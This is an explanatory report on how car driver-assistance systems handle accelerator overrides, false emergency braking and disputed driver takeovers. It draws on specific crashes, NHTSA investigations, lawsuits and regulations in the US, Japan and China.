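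There is also no public account of whether the car warned Butler, whether its cabin camera showed his eyes open, or whether emergency braking was available. No final NTSB report, trial verdict or ruling in the family's lawsuit was publicly known by early December 2026.

### Two different presses

| | Key Largo, 2019 | Katy, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| System | Autopilot | FSD (Supervised) |
| Accelerator | At most 20% | 100% |
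| Speed and speed limit | 62 mph, limit 45 | Over 70 mph, limit 30 |
| Time under override | About a minute | About six seconds |
| Road suited to the system, according to Tesla | No | Yes |
| What was steering | Autosteer, until 1.65 seconds before impact | Not established |
| Driver's account | Reaching for a dropped phone | Passed out |
| Emergency braking | Did not activate; the parties dispute whether it could have | No public finding |

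A Marquette Law School article compared the crashes before the NTSB had published anything, and suggested that the cars might share a problem. In both crashes, the driver was pressing the accelerator, and the car left the road and hit something large and stationary. In Key Largo, the car had detected the end of the drivable space but did nothing. In a comment on the article, a reader named Nkozi Knight objected that a driver who floors the pedal is actively controlling the car, whereas the Key Largo case was about relying too much on limited automation.

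Knight is right that the size of the press matters. McGee used his foot to make a small, steady correction to a speed limit he disliked, and left the rest of the driving to the car. A full press on a residential street does not look like such a correction. But "active control" assumes that the driver meant to press the accelerator, which is uncertain in Katy. If Butler was unconscious or had pressed the wrong pedal, the car gave full authority over its speed to someone who was not controlling it.

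### When should the car refuse?

No system that detects mistaken presses would have stopped McGee, because holding the pedal at 20 per cent for a minute looks like ordinary driving. The sign of danger in Key Largo was that he wasn't watching the road. A car with a camera facing the driver could let the accelerator override the automation only while the driver is looking ahead. If the driver looked down for more than two or three seconds, the car could sound an alarm, then ignore the pedal and slow gently to the cruise control's limit.

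If such a rule were triggered wrongly, the driver would lose only a little speed and could get it back by looking up. The rule would have to allow a glance in the mirror during overtaking. Tesla argued that only four cars had driver-facing cameras for this purpose in 2019, so the rule is fairer as a standard for cars now than as a criticism of McGee's. His car would also still have approached a stop sign at 45 mph, so the alarm would probably have helped more than the lower speed.

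The full press in Katy is closer to what engineers call pedal error, in which the driver presses the accelerator instead of the brake. The car can't sense which pedal the driver meant to press, so it has to infer the mistake from the circumstances. Most systems respond to a hard or sudden press when the car is stationary or moving slowly and its sensors detect an obstacle close ahead. They cut the motor's power, and many also brake.

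The obstacle makes the inference much safer. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of mistaken presses and wrongly flags one deliberate press in 1,000. If only one full press in 100,000 is a mistake, as might be true across all driving, the car makes about 110 wrong refusals for every correct one. If the car is standing a metre from a wall, there are few good reasons to floor the accelerator, and perhaps one full press in ten is a mistake. The same detector then makes 100 correct refusals for every wrong one. (All the rates are invented.)

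Toyota has also sold a system in Japan that works even when no obstacle is present. It detects accelerator presses that resemble those in real pedal-error crashes. Toyota used data from connected cars to exclude situations in which people often accelerate hard on purpose, such as turning across traffic. This approach covers more crashes but depends more on guessing what the driver wants.

### Regulation 175 and Japan's mandate

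UN Regulation 175, in force since 2025, sets an international standard for "acceleration control for pedal error". The tester presses the accelerator of a stationary car all the way down, with an obstacle 1 metre ahead in one test and 1.5 metres ahead in another. The car must either avoid the obstacle or hit it at no more than 8 km/h and at least 30 per cent slower than it would without the system.

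Without the system, a car with acceleration $a$ reaches an obstacle at distance $d$ with speed

$$v = \sqrt{2ad}$$

A car that accelerates from rest at 3 metres per second squared hits an obstacle 1.5 metres away at 10.8 km/h. A 30 per cent reduction brings this down to 7.6 km/h, which also meets the 8 km/h limit. At 5 metres per second squared, the car would hit the obstacle at 13.9 km/h. A 30 per cent reduction would bring this down to 9.8 km/h, which is still above 8 km/h, so the fixed limit is stricter in this case.

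Countries that apply a UN regulation do not have to make the equipment compulsory, but Japan will require it in new passenger cars with automatic transmissions from September 2028, and in imported ones a year later. Its drivers are ageing, and it has had several notorious pedal-error crashes. In April 2019, six days before the Key Largo crash, an 87-year-old man drove through a junction in the Ikebukuro district of Tokyo at more than 90 km/h and killed a woman and her young daughter. He blamed the car, but a court found that he had mistaken the accelerator for the brake.

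The standing-start test does not cover that crash or the one in Katy, because both cars were already moving and neither had an obstacle within 1.5 metres when the driver first pressed the pedal. A car could pass the test and still accelerate to 73 mph on a residential street.

The evidence of benefit comes mainly from low-speed crashes too. Toyota examined crashes in car parks and reported about 70 per cent fewer pedal-error crashes among cars with its obstacle-detecting system than among cars without it. An effect this large is plausible for a system aimed at this kind of crash, but Toyota was evaluating its own product, and owners who pay for safety equipment may drive differently from those who don't. The comparison is also weak evidence about deaths, because most crashes in car parks damage only property.

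### Blocking a deliberate escape

A driver sometimes has a good reason to accelerate towards an obstacle. A car trapped between the barriers of a level crossing may have to break through one, and a driver under attack may need to push past whatever is blocking the way. Drivers also use the accelerator to cancel automatic braking that they think was triggered by mistake. A system that blocked every hard press near an obstacle would prevent drivers from doing any of these things.

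One solution is for the car to restore full power once the driver has held the accelerator down for several seconds. A driver on a level crossing could then still escape, though only after a delay. But people who mistake the accelerator for the brake also hold it down, and they press harder when the car does not stop. In Katy, such a rule might have restored full power before the six seconds were over.

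Requiring the driver to release the pedal and press it again would separate the two cases better, because a driver convinced they are pressing the brake is less likely to do this. A panicking driver may still do it by pumping the pedal. A driver on a level crossing would also have to know to release and press again, so the car should display the instruction as soon as it overrides the pedal.

Another compromise is to allow only gentle acceleration towards an obstacle. A trapped driver could still push through a light barrier, while a mistaken press would do less damage. In the Katy example, a car that accelerated at 1 metre per second squared from 16 km/h would have reached the house after about 11 seconds, at roughly 56 km/h. A crash at that speed could still kill, but there would be almost twice as long for the driver to steer or brake, or for the system to detect that something is wrong.

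Cutting the power and braking would do much more. In the same example, the car passes the 30 mph limit about 1.9 seconds after the pedal goes down, with more than 90 metres left, and could stop from there in about 12 metres. The difficulty is deciding, in less than two seconds, that the press is a mistake. The street's speed limit, the approaching end of the road and the lack of steering response would all be useful clues. A car running FSD already processes much of this information to drive.

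### What Tesla's own system does

Tesla's pedal-error feature is called Obstacle-Aware Acceleration in its owner's manuals. If the car is stopped or moving at less than 10 mph (16 km/h) and detects an object immediately in its path, the feature can reduce the motor's torque when the driver presses the accelerator, and in some cases apply the brakes. Tesla describes it as a way to reduce the force of a collision, not to prevent one. In the manual's example, a driver presses hard on the accelerator while parked in front of a closed garage door, and the car still hits the door but does less damage.

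Based on this description, the feature would not have helped in either crash. McGee was travelling at six times the maximum speed at which it works. In Katy, the car might have been slow enough when the pedal first went down, but the house was probably too far away to count as immediately ahead. By the time the house was close, the car was going much too fast.

Tesla is now moving towards systems that act at higher speeds. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) reports that the company is rolling out Automatic Collision Evasion, which lets the self-driving software intervene while the driver is in manual control. It is unclear how the system responds when the driver is pressing the accelerator. If a full press still cancels the intervention, the system would offer little protection in a crash like the one in Katy. Otherwise, Tesla will have to decide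 how a driver who needs to accelerate can override it.

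## Automatic braking that the driver did not want

In Key Largo and Katy, a driver's foot was on the accelerator as the car approached something it should have stopped for. Drivers also press the accelerator to override unnecessary braking, which engineers call false braking and many owners call phantom braking. The car may brake for something that isn't an obstacle, such as the shadow of a bridge, or for a real but harmless object, such as a parked car beside a bend. The driver has to notice that the car is slowing, check the road and press the accelerator, while the traffic behind closes in.

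Suppose the driver behind slows by the same amount and equally hard, but $\tau$ seconds later. If the first car loses a speed of $\Delta v$, the gap between them shrinks by

$$\Delta d = \Delta v \times \tau$$

The danger of a rear-end collision depends largely on how much speed the first car loses before its driver can stop the braking. If it loses 24 km/h and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, the gap shrinks by 10 metres. At 110 km/h, a driver following one second behind is about 31 metres back, which is enough room. If the first car brakes to a standstill, the driver behind needs a gap of at least 46 metres to avoid a collision, so the same driver hits it.

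### Cruise control and emergency braking

Adaptive cruise control brakes often and moderately. The international standard ISO 15622 limits its average braking to 3.5 metres per second squared at motorway speeds, and a light press on the accelerator normally overrides the system. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) can slow the car at 8 metres per second squared or more on a dry road, and the driver usually has to act more forcefully to cancel it.

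If a driver takes 1.5 seconds to override false braking, the car loses at most about 19 km/h under cruise control, but 43 km/h under emergency braking. In the Teslas that NHTSA investigated, emergency braking came with a sound and a visual warning, while cruise control could slow the car without any alarm.

### The Tesla investigation

NHTSA opened its investigation of Tesla's false braking, PE22-002, on 16 February 2022. The *ODI Resume* (2022), the opening summary by NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, lists 354 complaints in nine months about 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars. Drivers using adaptive cruise control and related features said their cars braked suddenly at highway speeds, often several times in one drive. The count had reached 758 by 4 May, when NHTSA (2022) wrote to Tesla for data.

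Publicity probably accounts for some of that increase. According to NHTSA's closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2026), complaints coincided with media coverage, an earlier Tesla recall and the opening of the investigation.

The agency received 1,182 complaints, and Tesla had 25,731 reports. Excluding duplicates, there were 25,900 complaints and reports for 695,000 cars, with no crashes or injuries. The car usually lost 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) over one to three seconds with no vehicle ahead in its lane. Many drivers described sunny weather and shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes.

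In Tesla's data, some of the behavior coincided with the company's move in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone, which may partly explain it. Radar measures distance and closing speed directly, while a camera system has to infer them from images and so might mistake a dark shadow for an obstacle. But the timing is weak evidence of a cause, and radar also produces false alarms, for example from metal bridges.

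Tesla released two software updates to address the problem in February and March 2022. NHTSA counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 before it closed its investigation. The updates may well have helped, but some owners may have grown used to the problem and stopped reporting it.

The agency closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla, citing "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers". The braking had not moved the cars sideways or closed the gap to the vehicles behind enough to cause a collision. The numbers support this, because when none of $n$ independent events ends in a crash, the true crash rate is probably below $3/n$ (with 95 per cent confidence), which here is about one in 8,600. The reports are not a random sample, but an owner hit from behind had more reason to complain than one who wasn't. The reports could still miss a crash further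 back, between two cars that had to brake in turn.

NHTSA stated in the same document that closing the investigation was not a finding that the cars have no safety defect, and the agency can act again. The closing summary covers only braking by TACC, Autopilot and FSD, although NHTSA's 2022 letter had also asked about false collision warnings and unnecessary emergency braking. The summary therefore doesn't settle whether Tesla's emergency braking activates falsely. A few drivers may have experienced such false activations, since losing 20 mph in one second requires a deceleration of 8.9 metres per second squared, far more than cruise control should apply.

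Repeated false braking may also have changed how people drive, which complaint counts would not show. A driver who expects false braking may keep a foot lightly on the accelerator to prevent it, but then the cruise control does not brake for real hazards either, as in Key Largo.

### Honda and Hyundai

The Honda cases concern emergency braking, which Honda calls the Collision Mitigation Braking System. NHTSA opened the first investigation in February 2022, with 278 complaints and six alleged crashes (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2022). In April 2024 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which is required before it can demand a recall, and widened it to about 3 million CR-Vs and Accords (Carrier Management, 2024). A second analysis covers the Insight and Passport (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2025).

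Hyundai recalled cars because software in their front cameras could make the emergency braking start too early and unexpectedly, according to NHTSA (2026). Consumer Reports (2026) gives the numbers of reports, crashes and injuries.

| | Tesla Model 3 and Y | Honda CR-V and Accord | Honda Insight and Passport | Hyundai Tucson and Santa Cruz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System that braked | Cruise control, Autopilot or FSD | AEB | AEB | AEB |
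| Cars | 695,000 | About 3 million | 295,125 | 421,078 |
| Reports from all sources | 25,900 | 2,876 | 475 | 376 |
| Alleged crashes | 0 | 47 | 3 | 4 |
| Injuries | 0 | 93 incidents | 2 or 3 incidents | 4 people |
| Outcome | Closed, June 2026 | No closure or recall found | No closure or recall found | Recalled, May 2026 |

About 1.6 per cent of the CR-V and Accord reports involve a crash, compared with none of the far more numerous Tesla reports. This difference would make sense if emergency braking slows the car more and is harder to cancel. The comparison is rough, because the companies collect reports differently and crashes are more likely to be reported than near misses. The CR-V and Accord also have more injury incidents than crashes, presumably because hard braking can hurt people in the car without a collision.

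Honda told NHTSA that some customers may not have understood the system and its limitations. But NHTSA, which had received 1,294 complaints about the two models by then, reported that many owners said dealers could not reproduce the problem or had called it normal operation. Honda's explanation is reasonable if the car brakes for a real vehicle that the driver considers harmless. It is less convincing when the road is empty, because even an owner who understands the system can't prevent the braking.

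Hyundai's cars had about one report for every 1,100 vehicles, roughly the same rate as the Honda CR-V and Accord. But the recalled Hyundais were all 2025 and 2026 models, whereas some of the Hondas had been on the road for seven years. Hyundai had traced its problem to software that dealers could update. The Honda investigations had produced no public finding of a defect by early December 2026. CarComplaints' *Honda Engineering Analysis EA25002* still listed the second investigation as pending a year earlier.

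A federal trial in California in March 2026 did not settle the matter either. Honda argued that its system was not "perfect" but was not defective, in a case covering more than 100,000 drivers, according to Law360's *Kathleen A. Cadena et al v. American Honda Motor Co., Inc*. The jury rejected the contract claims but deadlocked on a claim under California consumer law, according to Daily Journal's *Jury delivers partial verdict for Honda in braking defect class action* (2026), so the verdict was not the complete win described in Carscoops' *CR-V And Accord Owners Lose Eight-Year Phantom Braking Case Against Honda*.

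### How hard should the driver have to press?

If a light press on the accelerator cancels emergency braking, a startled or confused driver can cancel it when it is needed. But if even a hard press doesn't cancel it, the driver cannot stop the car from braking when there is no danger.

Pedal position alone does not show whether a driver means to override the braking. A distracted driver approaching a stopped lorry may already be pressing the accelerator when the emergency braking starts. If that steady press counted as an override, the system would not brake for many of the drivers who need it most. The system therefore has to detect a change, such as a further or faster press, or a release followed by a new press. In its *Information Request ID EA24002-01* (2024), NHTSA asked Honda which driver inputs override the braking, how large they must be, how long they must last, and whether a driver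 must first release the accelerator completely. A full release makes the driver's intention clearer, but the car keeps slowing in the meantime.

Tesla's owner's manuals list three driver actions that stop emergency braking: turning the wheel sharply, pressing and releasing the brake pedal, and accelerating hard. UN Regulation No. 152, which covers emergency braking in cars, requires that the driver be able to interrupt the braking. It gives pressing the accelerator to the floor and using the indicator as examples of actions that show the driver is aware of the emergency. Neither Tesla nor Honda appears to have published how large an input its cars require to stop the braking.

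Each of these signs can mislead the system. Flooring the accelerator may be a pedal error, as it may have been in Katy, and a fast press can come from determination or panic. Sharp steering is probably the best sign of awareness, and there is also a physical reason to ease the brakes when it happens. The tyres have to share their grip between braking and turning:

$$a_{brake}^2 + a_{turn}^2 \le a_{max}^2$$

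If the tyres can provide a total acceleration of at most 8 metres per second squared, braking at 6 leaves about 5.3 for turning, and braking at 8 leaves none. A car that kept braking at the limit could therefore prevent a swerve that would have avoided the crash. But a driver may turn the wheel sharply by accident because the braking has thrown them forward.

The Honda figures can help weigh the two errors. If 1.6 per cent of false emergency braking activations end in a crash when the driver can't stop them, and cancelling a correct intervention always causes a crash, then one such cancellation causes as many crashes as about 60 false activations. This favours a high threshold for cancelling emergency braking, even if it annoys drivers. A low threshold makes sense for cruise control, because its false braking is milder and emergency braking should remain as a backup. The parties in the Key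 Largo case disputed whether pressing the pedal had disabled that backup.

An override can be useful even if it doesn't restore full speed. In a complaint reproduced in VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11579196*, the owner of a 2024 CR-V described sudden emergency braking at about 25 mph (40 km/h), halfway through a junction. According to the complaint, the driver immediately pressed the accelerator and kept the car from stopping completely. This single account is unverified, and the investigation did not cover that model year.

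### The US standard

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, which NHTSA issued in May 2024, will require automatic emergency braking in new cars and light trucks. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* explains that cars must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h). They must also start braking for an imminent collision with a vehicle at up to 90 mph, and with a pedestrian at up to 45 mph.

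High speeds make false alarms harder to prevent. A car braking at 8 metres per second squared needs about 48 metres to stop from 62 mph and 11 metres from 30 mph. If the sensors misjudge an object's direction by 2 degrees, its estimated position is off by 1.7 metres at the longer distance and 0.4 metres at the shorter one. The larger error can make a car parked at the roadside appear to be in the driver's lane.

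The standard includes tests intended to limit false activation, according to *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031* (Jacob, 2026). NHTSA's summary of the standard covers speeds and crash scenarios but does not specify which pedal movement should cancel the braking. A change in November 2024 clarified the warning signals and corrected a pedestrian test, according to *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024). Carmakers challenged the standard in court in January 2025, but the case has been on hold since February 2025.

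On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for most manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. The title of its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, is misleading because the 2029 date stands until the agency adopts a final rule. In preliminary tests, 2025 cars did not consistently avoid collisions at high speed and in low light. The agency also asked for data on false braking and the risks of unexpected braking, so it may change more than the date. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

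### Crashes prevented and crashes caused

NHTSA projected that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year. In 2025, the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, through which carmakers share data with NHTSA, reported from real crash data that emergency braking cut crashes into the vehicle ahead by 46 per cent in 2015–17 models and 52 per cent in 2021–23 models.

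Suppose that, without emergency braking, one car in 200 would hit the vehicle ahead in a given year (an invented rate). Among 3 million Hondas, a system that prevented half of these crashes would prevent 7,500 a year. Even if only one in 50 crashes caused by false braking had been reported, the 47 alleged crashes would represent 2,350 over several years.

Cars with emergency braking may also be hit from behind more often. In a 2017 study for IIHS, Jessica Cicchino found that cars with collision warning and emergency braking ran into the vehicle ahead 50 per cent less often but were struck from behind 20 per cent more often. Every two-car rear-end crash has one striking car and one struck car, so the two rates should start out roughly equal, and the system would prevent about 50 crashes for every 20 it adds. Correct emergency braking probably accounts for some of the added crashes, because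 a car that stops just short of the one ahead can still be hit by the one behind.

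## Disputed takeovers: what complaints, lawsuits and vehicle logs show

Some drivers say they tried to take over before a crash, but that the car resisted their input or gave up control too late. These two complaints call for different remedies. The carmaker often replies that the system was already off, and neither side usually publishes enough data to settle the dispute.

Drivers can easily confuse a contest of forces with a late takeover, because in both they steer and the car carries on towards the crash. In a contest of forces, the driver turns the wheel while the system keeps steering somewhere else. A lower override threshold or a weaker steering motor would help. In a late takeover, the system gives way at once, but the car is already too close to the obstacle for the driver to avoid it. Making the wheel easier to turn wouldn't help, because the driver needed an earlier warning or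 a system that didn't drive towards the obstacle.

A detailed log could show whether the driver and the system were fighting over the wheel or the driver already had control. If the driver is pushing on the wheel but it stays still or moves the other way, that suggests a fight. If the wheel follows the driver's hands and the system is off, the driver has control, and the outcome depends on how much road is left. No torque readings are public for the crashes in Brea, Houston and Tongling.

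### Brea, November 2021

On 3 November 2021, a Model Y running FSD Beta turned left into the wrong lane in Brea, California, and another vehicle hit it. In an anonymous complaint to NHTSA, the driver wrote that the car gave an alert halfway through the turn and that, when the driver tried to steer away, "the car by itself took control and forced itself into the incorrect lane". According to Fox Business' *NHTSA investigating first report of Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' crash*, this was the first crash involving FSD Beta that a driver had reported to the agency.

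Taken literally, the complaint describes the driver and FSD steering against each other. This could have happened, because FSD releases the steering only when the driver turns the wheel hard enough, and a worried driver's first correction might be too light. But a late takeover would also fit the complaint. If the car was moving at 20 km/h and pointing 45 degrees across the lanes when the alert sounded, it would have crossed a 3.6-metre lane in about 0.9 seconds. That is hardly enough time to notice an alert and decide which way to turn.

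NHTSA confirmed that it had contacted Tesla and was informally looking into the complaint. No log data, reply from Tesla or conclusion about the crash appears to have been made public since, so the claim that the car resisted the driver's input still rests on one unverified account. In February 2023, Tesla recalled FSD Beta because it could behave unsafely around intersections, for example by driving straight on from a turn-only lane. The recall summary in NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), a case page that the agency later updated, mentions neither Brea nor drivers who could not override the system.

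### Houston, August 2025

On 18 August 2025, Justine Saint Amour was driving a 2024 Cybertruck in Houston, with her one-year-old child in the back, when it reached a Y-shaped split on an overpass. The truck should have followed the curve to the right, but in the dashcam video it barely turns before it hits a concrete barrier, according to Fox Business' *Video shows Cybertruck nearly drive mom and baby off overpass*. The child was unhurt. Saint Amour's lawyer says she injured her shoulder, neck and back.

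She is suing Tesla for $1 million in a Texas state court. Her complaint, quoted in the CarComplaints article *Justine Saint Amour v. Tesla*, says that when the truck headed for the barrier, she disengaged the self-driving mode and took the wheel, "but it was too late". The complaint also calls it a defect to make a person "transition from not driving to driving". Fox 26 Houston's *'That's not self-driving'* reports a further allegation that the truck's emergency braking cannot effectively override the driving software if that software "freezes or lags".

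Tesla North's *Tesla Fights $1M Crash Lawsuit* (2026) reports that she also alleges the steering was "unresponsive". That would be a different accusation, and it is not in the complaint's description of the crash, as quoted by CarComplaints. It would also need different evidence, because the Cybertruck has steer-by-wire and its steering wheel can turn without the road wheels following. A log would have to contain the angles of both the steering wheel and the road wheels to show whether the truck responded to her steering.

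Tesla's case so far consists of a post and a court filing. On 18 March 2026, Elon Musk wrote on X that logs show the driver "disengaged Autopilot four seconds before crashing". Teslarati wrote that Tesla would probably have to prove this in court. In its filing, Tesla blames Saint Amour for failing to take reasonable care and demands a jury trial. CarComplaints' account of the filing mentions no log data, and the logs do not appear to be public.

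If Saint Amour had full control of the truck for four seconds, she probably had plenty of time to stop. Her complaint does not give the speed, but at 90 km/h the truck would have covered 100 metres in that time. A driver who took one second to react and then braked at 8 metres per second squared would have stopped in about 64 metres.

But Musk's figure is hard to reconcile with her account. If she took over because the truck had failed to turn, it must already have been off course four seconds before impact. On a curve with a radius of 300 metres, a truck that runs straight on at 90 km/h is almost 17 metres off its path after four seconds. If the paved area at the split is narrower than that, she may have switched the system off before the truck had visibly gone off course, perhaps by accident. Alternatively, the truck may have followed part of the curve or been going more slowly, or the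 figure may be wrong. Site measurements and the video together would rule out some of these explanations.

Musk did not say in his post whether she steered, braked or used a button, or what the truck did during the four seconds. Electrek's *Tesla says FSD was off before Cybertruck crash* argues that the video is more troubling for FSD than his statement suggests. The four-second figure would support Tesla's case if the truck had been steering correctly until she switched FSD off, but hers if it had already missed the start of the curve.

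### Tongling, March 2025

Xiaomi published much more data after a fatal crash near Tongling, in Anhui province, China. On the night of 29 March 2025, three students were travelling in a Xiaomi SU7 with Navigate on Autopilot (NOA) switched on. NOA is the usual name in China for a Level 2 system that also follows a route. Roadworks had closed their carriageway and diverted traffic into the opposite one. The car hit a concrete barrier and caught fire, and all three died.

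孙 and 张 (2025), in *小米SU7高速碰撞起火酿惨剧*, reproduce the timeline that Xiaomi released three days later.

| Time | What Xiaomi reported |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | NOA switched on, speed 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | Mild distraction warning |
| 22:36:48 | Warning to hold the wheel |
| 22:44:24 | Warning of an obstacle ahead; the car begins to slow down |
| 22:44:25 | Driver takes over; wheel 22 degrees left, brake pedal at 31% |
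| 22:44:26 | Wheel 1 degree right, brake pedal at 38% |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | Impact |

The driver died without giving her own account. Her family and her passengers' families mainly asked why the car had caught fire and whether the doors had locked. Xiaomi says that she took over after the warning, steered and kept braking, and that the car hit the barrier at an estimated 97 km/h.

The car gave the warning about 64 metres from the obstacle, according to *三问小米SU7惨烈车祸* (2025), a Chinese newspaper report. At 116 km/h, it would cover that distance in about two seconds. Zhu Xichan, who studies vehicle safety at Tongji University, told the newspaper that the warning came too late and that the driver had pressed the brake pedal only about 30 per cent of the way.

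The late warning probably mattered more. A car travelling at 116 km/h and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 65 metres to stop, so even instant full braking would barely have been enough. A driver who braked fully after a one-second reaction would have hit the barrier at about 83 km/h, ignoring any slowing by the car itself during that second. Harder braking might have cut the impact speed by about 14 km/h. If the warning had come two seconds earlier, the same driver could have stopped well short of the barrier.

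The published figures look like those of a late takeover. At that speed, turning the wheel 22 degrees is a sharp swerve, and a system still keeping the car in its lane would have resisted it. However, Xiaomi released no torque data and gave times only to the second, so the gap between the warning and the takeover could be anything from almost zero to almost two seconds. *小米SU7事故后* (2025), an article in the Southern Metropolis Daily (南方都市报), quotes an industry specialist, Zhang Xiang, who objected that the company could choose what to disclose. The public had no way to check whether the system had fully released the steering.

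Automatic emergency braking did not start. Xiaomi said the braking system does not respond to obstacles such as traffic cones, water-filled barriers, stones and animals. Yet Xiaomi had advertised at a launch event that NOA could avoid roadworks, according to the same article. A driver who believed that had less reason to take over before the warning. Zhang Kangkang, a vehicle engineer at Tsinghua University, said that two seconds might not be enough time to take over, but that a minimum takeover time is a Level 3 concept. He added that a short warning at Level 2 does not shift responsibility to the car.

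### What followed in China

No official finding on the cause of the Tongling crash appears to be public. Chinese authorities usually do not release accident reports and forensic findings, according to Hindustan Times' *Locked doors trapped driver in fatal 2025 Xiaomi Corp crash*. Shen reports that Xiaomi gave its data to the authorities two days after the crash, so investigators may know much more than the timeline shows.

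In September 2025, Xiaomi recalled 116,887 Standard-version SU7s, the version that crashed near Tongling. *Xiaomi Auto to Recall Third of Delivered SU7 Amid ADAS Safety Risks* (Wu, 2025) puts this at almost a third of all SU7s delivered. With highway assistance on, some cars might not adequately recognise, warn of or handle rare extreme situations, which made a collision more likely if the driver did not intervene. The remedy was a software update, according to Jiemian News' *Xiaomi recalls 116,887 SU7 EVs over highway assist safety risk*. The defect described fits the Tongling crash, but the announcement as reported does not mention the crash and so is not a finding about it.

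China has also adopted its first mandatory safety standard for Level 2 systems, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers data recording, the interaction between driver and system, and user training, according to Li's *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released* (2026). The industry ministry had begun work on the standard in 2024, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles*, so the crash may have influenced it but did not prompt it. New rules on door handles are more closely linked to the crash, because regulators started drafting them afterwards, according to Bloomberg's *Xiaomi Driver Death Fuels China Push For New EV Door Design* (2025).

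In September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court issued guidance that may be the most useful change for disputes about takeovers. It allows courts to order carmakers to hand over true and complete driver-assistance data when they need it to establish the cause of a crash. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a guide to the country's rules, adds that the guidance also covers crashes to which both a driver's error and a defect in the car contributed. The guidance partly answers Zhang Xiang's objection about selective disclosure, although a court can only order a company to produce data that the car recorded and the company kept.

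### What each kind of record contains

Most new cars have an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of data when there is a crash. The US regulation, 49 CFR Part 563, requires these recorders to store speed, accelerator or throttle position and whether the brake is on, twice a second for the five seconds before the crash. Steering angle is optional, and the required data do not include steering torque or the status of the driver assistance. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 15 metres between samples, so a takeover in the last second may leave only one or two data points. In December 2024, NHTSA adopted a rule for future cars that extends the recording to 20 seconds at ten samples a second. That would cover the whole approach in most disputed takeovers but would still not show whether the system was steering.

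Carmakers' logs can contain much more, including the system's status, its warnings and the driver's inputs. They can also add to a driver's account. Global News' *Tesla driver in fatal Texas crash pressed accelerator 100%, NTSB probe says* reports that the driver in the Katy crash told police the car was on Autopilot, and that the recovered data showed the accelerator was also fully pressed.

However, the company with the most to lose often holds the logs. According to Electrek (2026), Tesla told the plaintiffs in the Key Largo case that the crash data did not exist, until an independent researcher recovered a "collision snapshot" that the car had automatically uploaded to the company. Tesla's statement about Houston may still be true, but this history is a good reason to want the full log, with its time stamps and definitions, before relying on one figure from it.

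Video is harder to dispute, but a forward-facing dashcam shows only the car's path. It can show when the Cybertruck should have turned, for example, but not what Saint Amour's hands were doing. Physical evidence can also help, as it did after a fatal Tesla crash in Spring, Texas, in 2021. Early reports suggested that nobody had been driving, but the NTSB concluded that the driver had hit the front airbag, deformed the steering wheel and then apparently moved to the back seat, according to Fortune (2023). The NTSB also found that the driver could not have used Autopilot on that street because it had no lane lines.

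A driver's complaint is often the only source for what the driver was trying to do. But NHTSA accepts complaints without requiring anyone to check them, and a driver who has just crashed may misremember the last second or have a reason to blame the car. In October 2026, a Tesla hit a parked police car on a closed freeway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators he had been asleep with FSD engaged. When Digital Trends described the case, his statement was still the main evidence that FSD had been on.

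### The 30-second rule

Under NHTSA's Standing General Order on crash reporting, in force since 2021, a Level 2 crash can be reportable if the system was on at any time during the 30 seconds before the crash, even if it was off at impact. The Houston crash falls well within that window, whichever side is right about the four seconds.

The 30-second window is deliberately wide. A car travelling at 110 km/h covers more than 900 metres in that time, so some reports concern drivers who had been steering without help for many seconds before they crashed. A report therefore shows that the system was on recently, but not whether it contributed to the crash.

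NHTSA amended the order in June 2025, keeping the window but relaxing other requirements. Companies now have five days to report a serious crash, instead of one. They must report a Level 2 crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, if it involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or if an airbag deploys. Before the change, they also had to report one if a vehicle needed towing.

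The relaxed rule saves companies from reporting many minor crashes but will also leave out some useful evidence about overrides. A car that scrapes along a barrier after its driver has taken over, or has accidentally switched off the automated steering, may need a tow truck without setting off an airbag. If the number of Level 2 reports falls after June 2025, part of the fall will come from the new criteria rather than from safer cars.

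### Why "disengaged before impact" does not settle the cause

In June 2022, NHTSA reported on 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before the first impact. In the crashes with video, an attentive driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds.

In a typical crash of this kind, Autopilot therefore controlled the car for most of the approach, although it may have been off at impact. A car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres in one second, and a driver who takes a second to react cannot change anything in that distance.

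The cause of a crash depends on what the car was doing when the crash was still avoidable, and on whether the driver had enough warning to act. The late switch-off therefore does not show that Autopilot caused the crashes either. The drivers were supposed to be watching the road, and in the 11 crashes for which NHTSA found more detailed data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. A system may give up control because it has just detected a situation it can't handle, or because another safety function has taken over, so the late switch-off isn't evidence for some critics' suspicion that Tesla designed Autopilot to switch off to avoid blame.

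A useful comparison is between the time the driver had, $t_{off}$, and the time the driver needed:

$$t_{off} \ge t_{react} + t_{manoeuvre}$$

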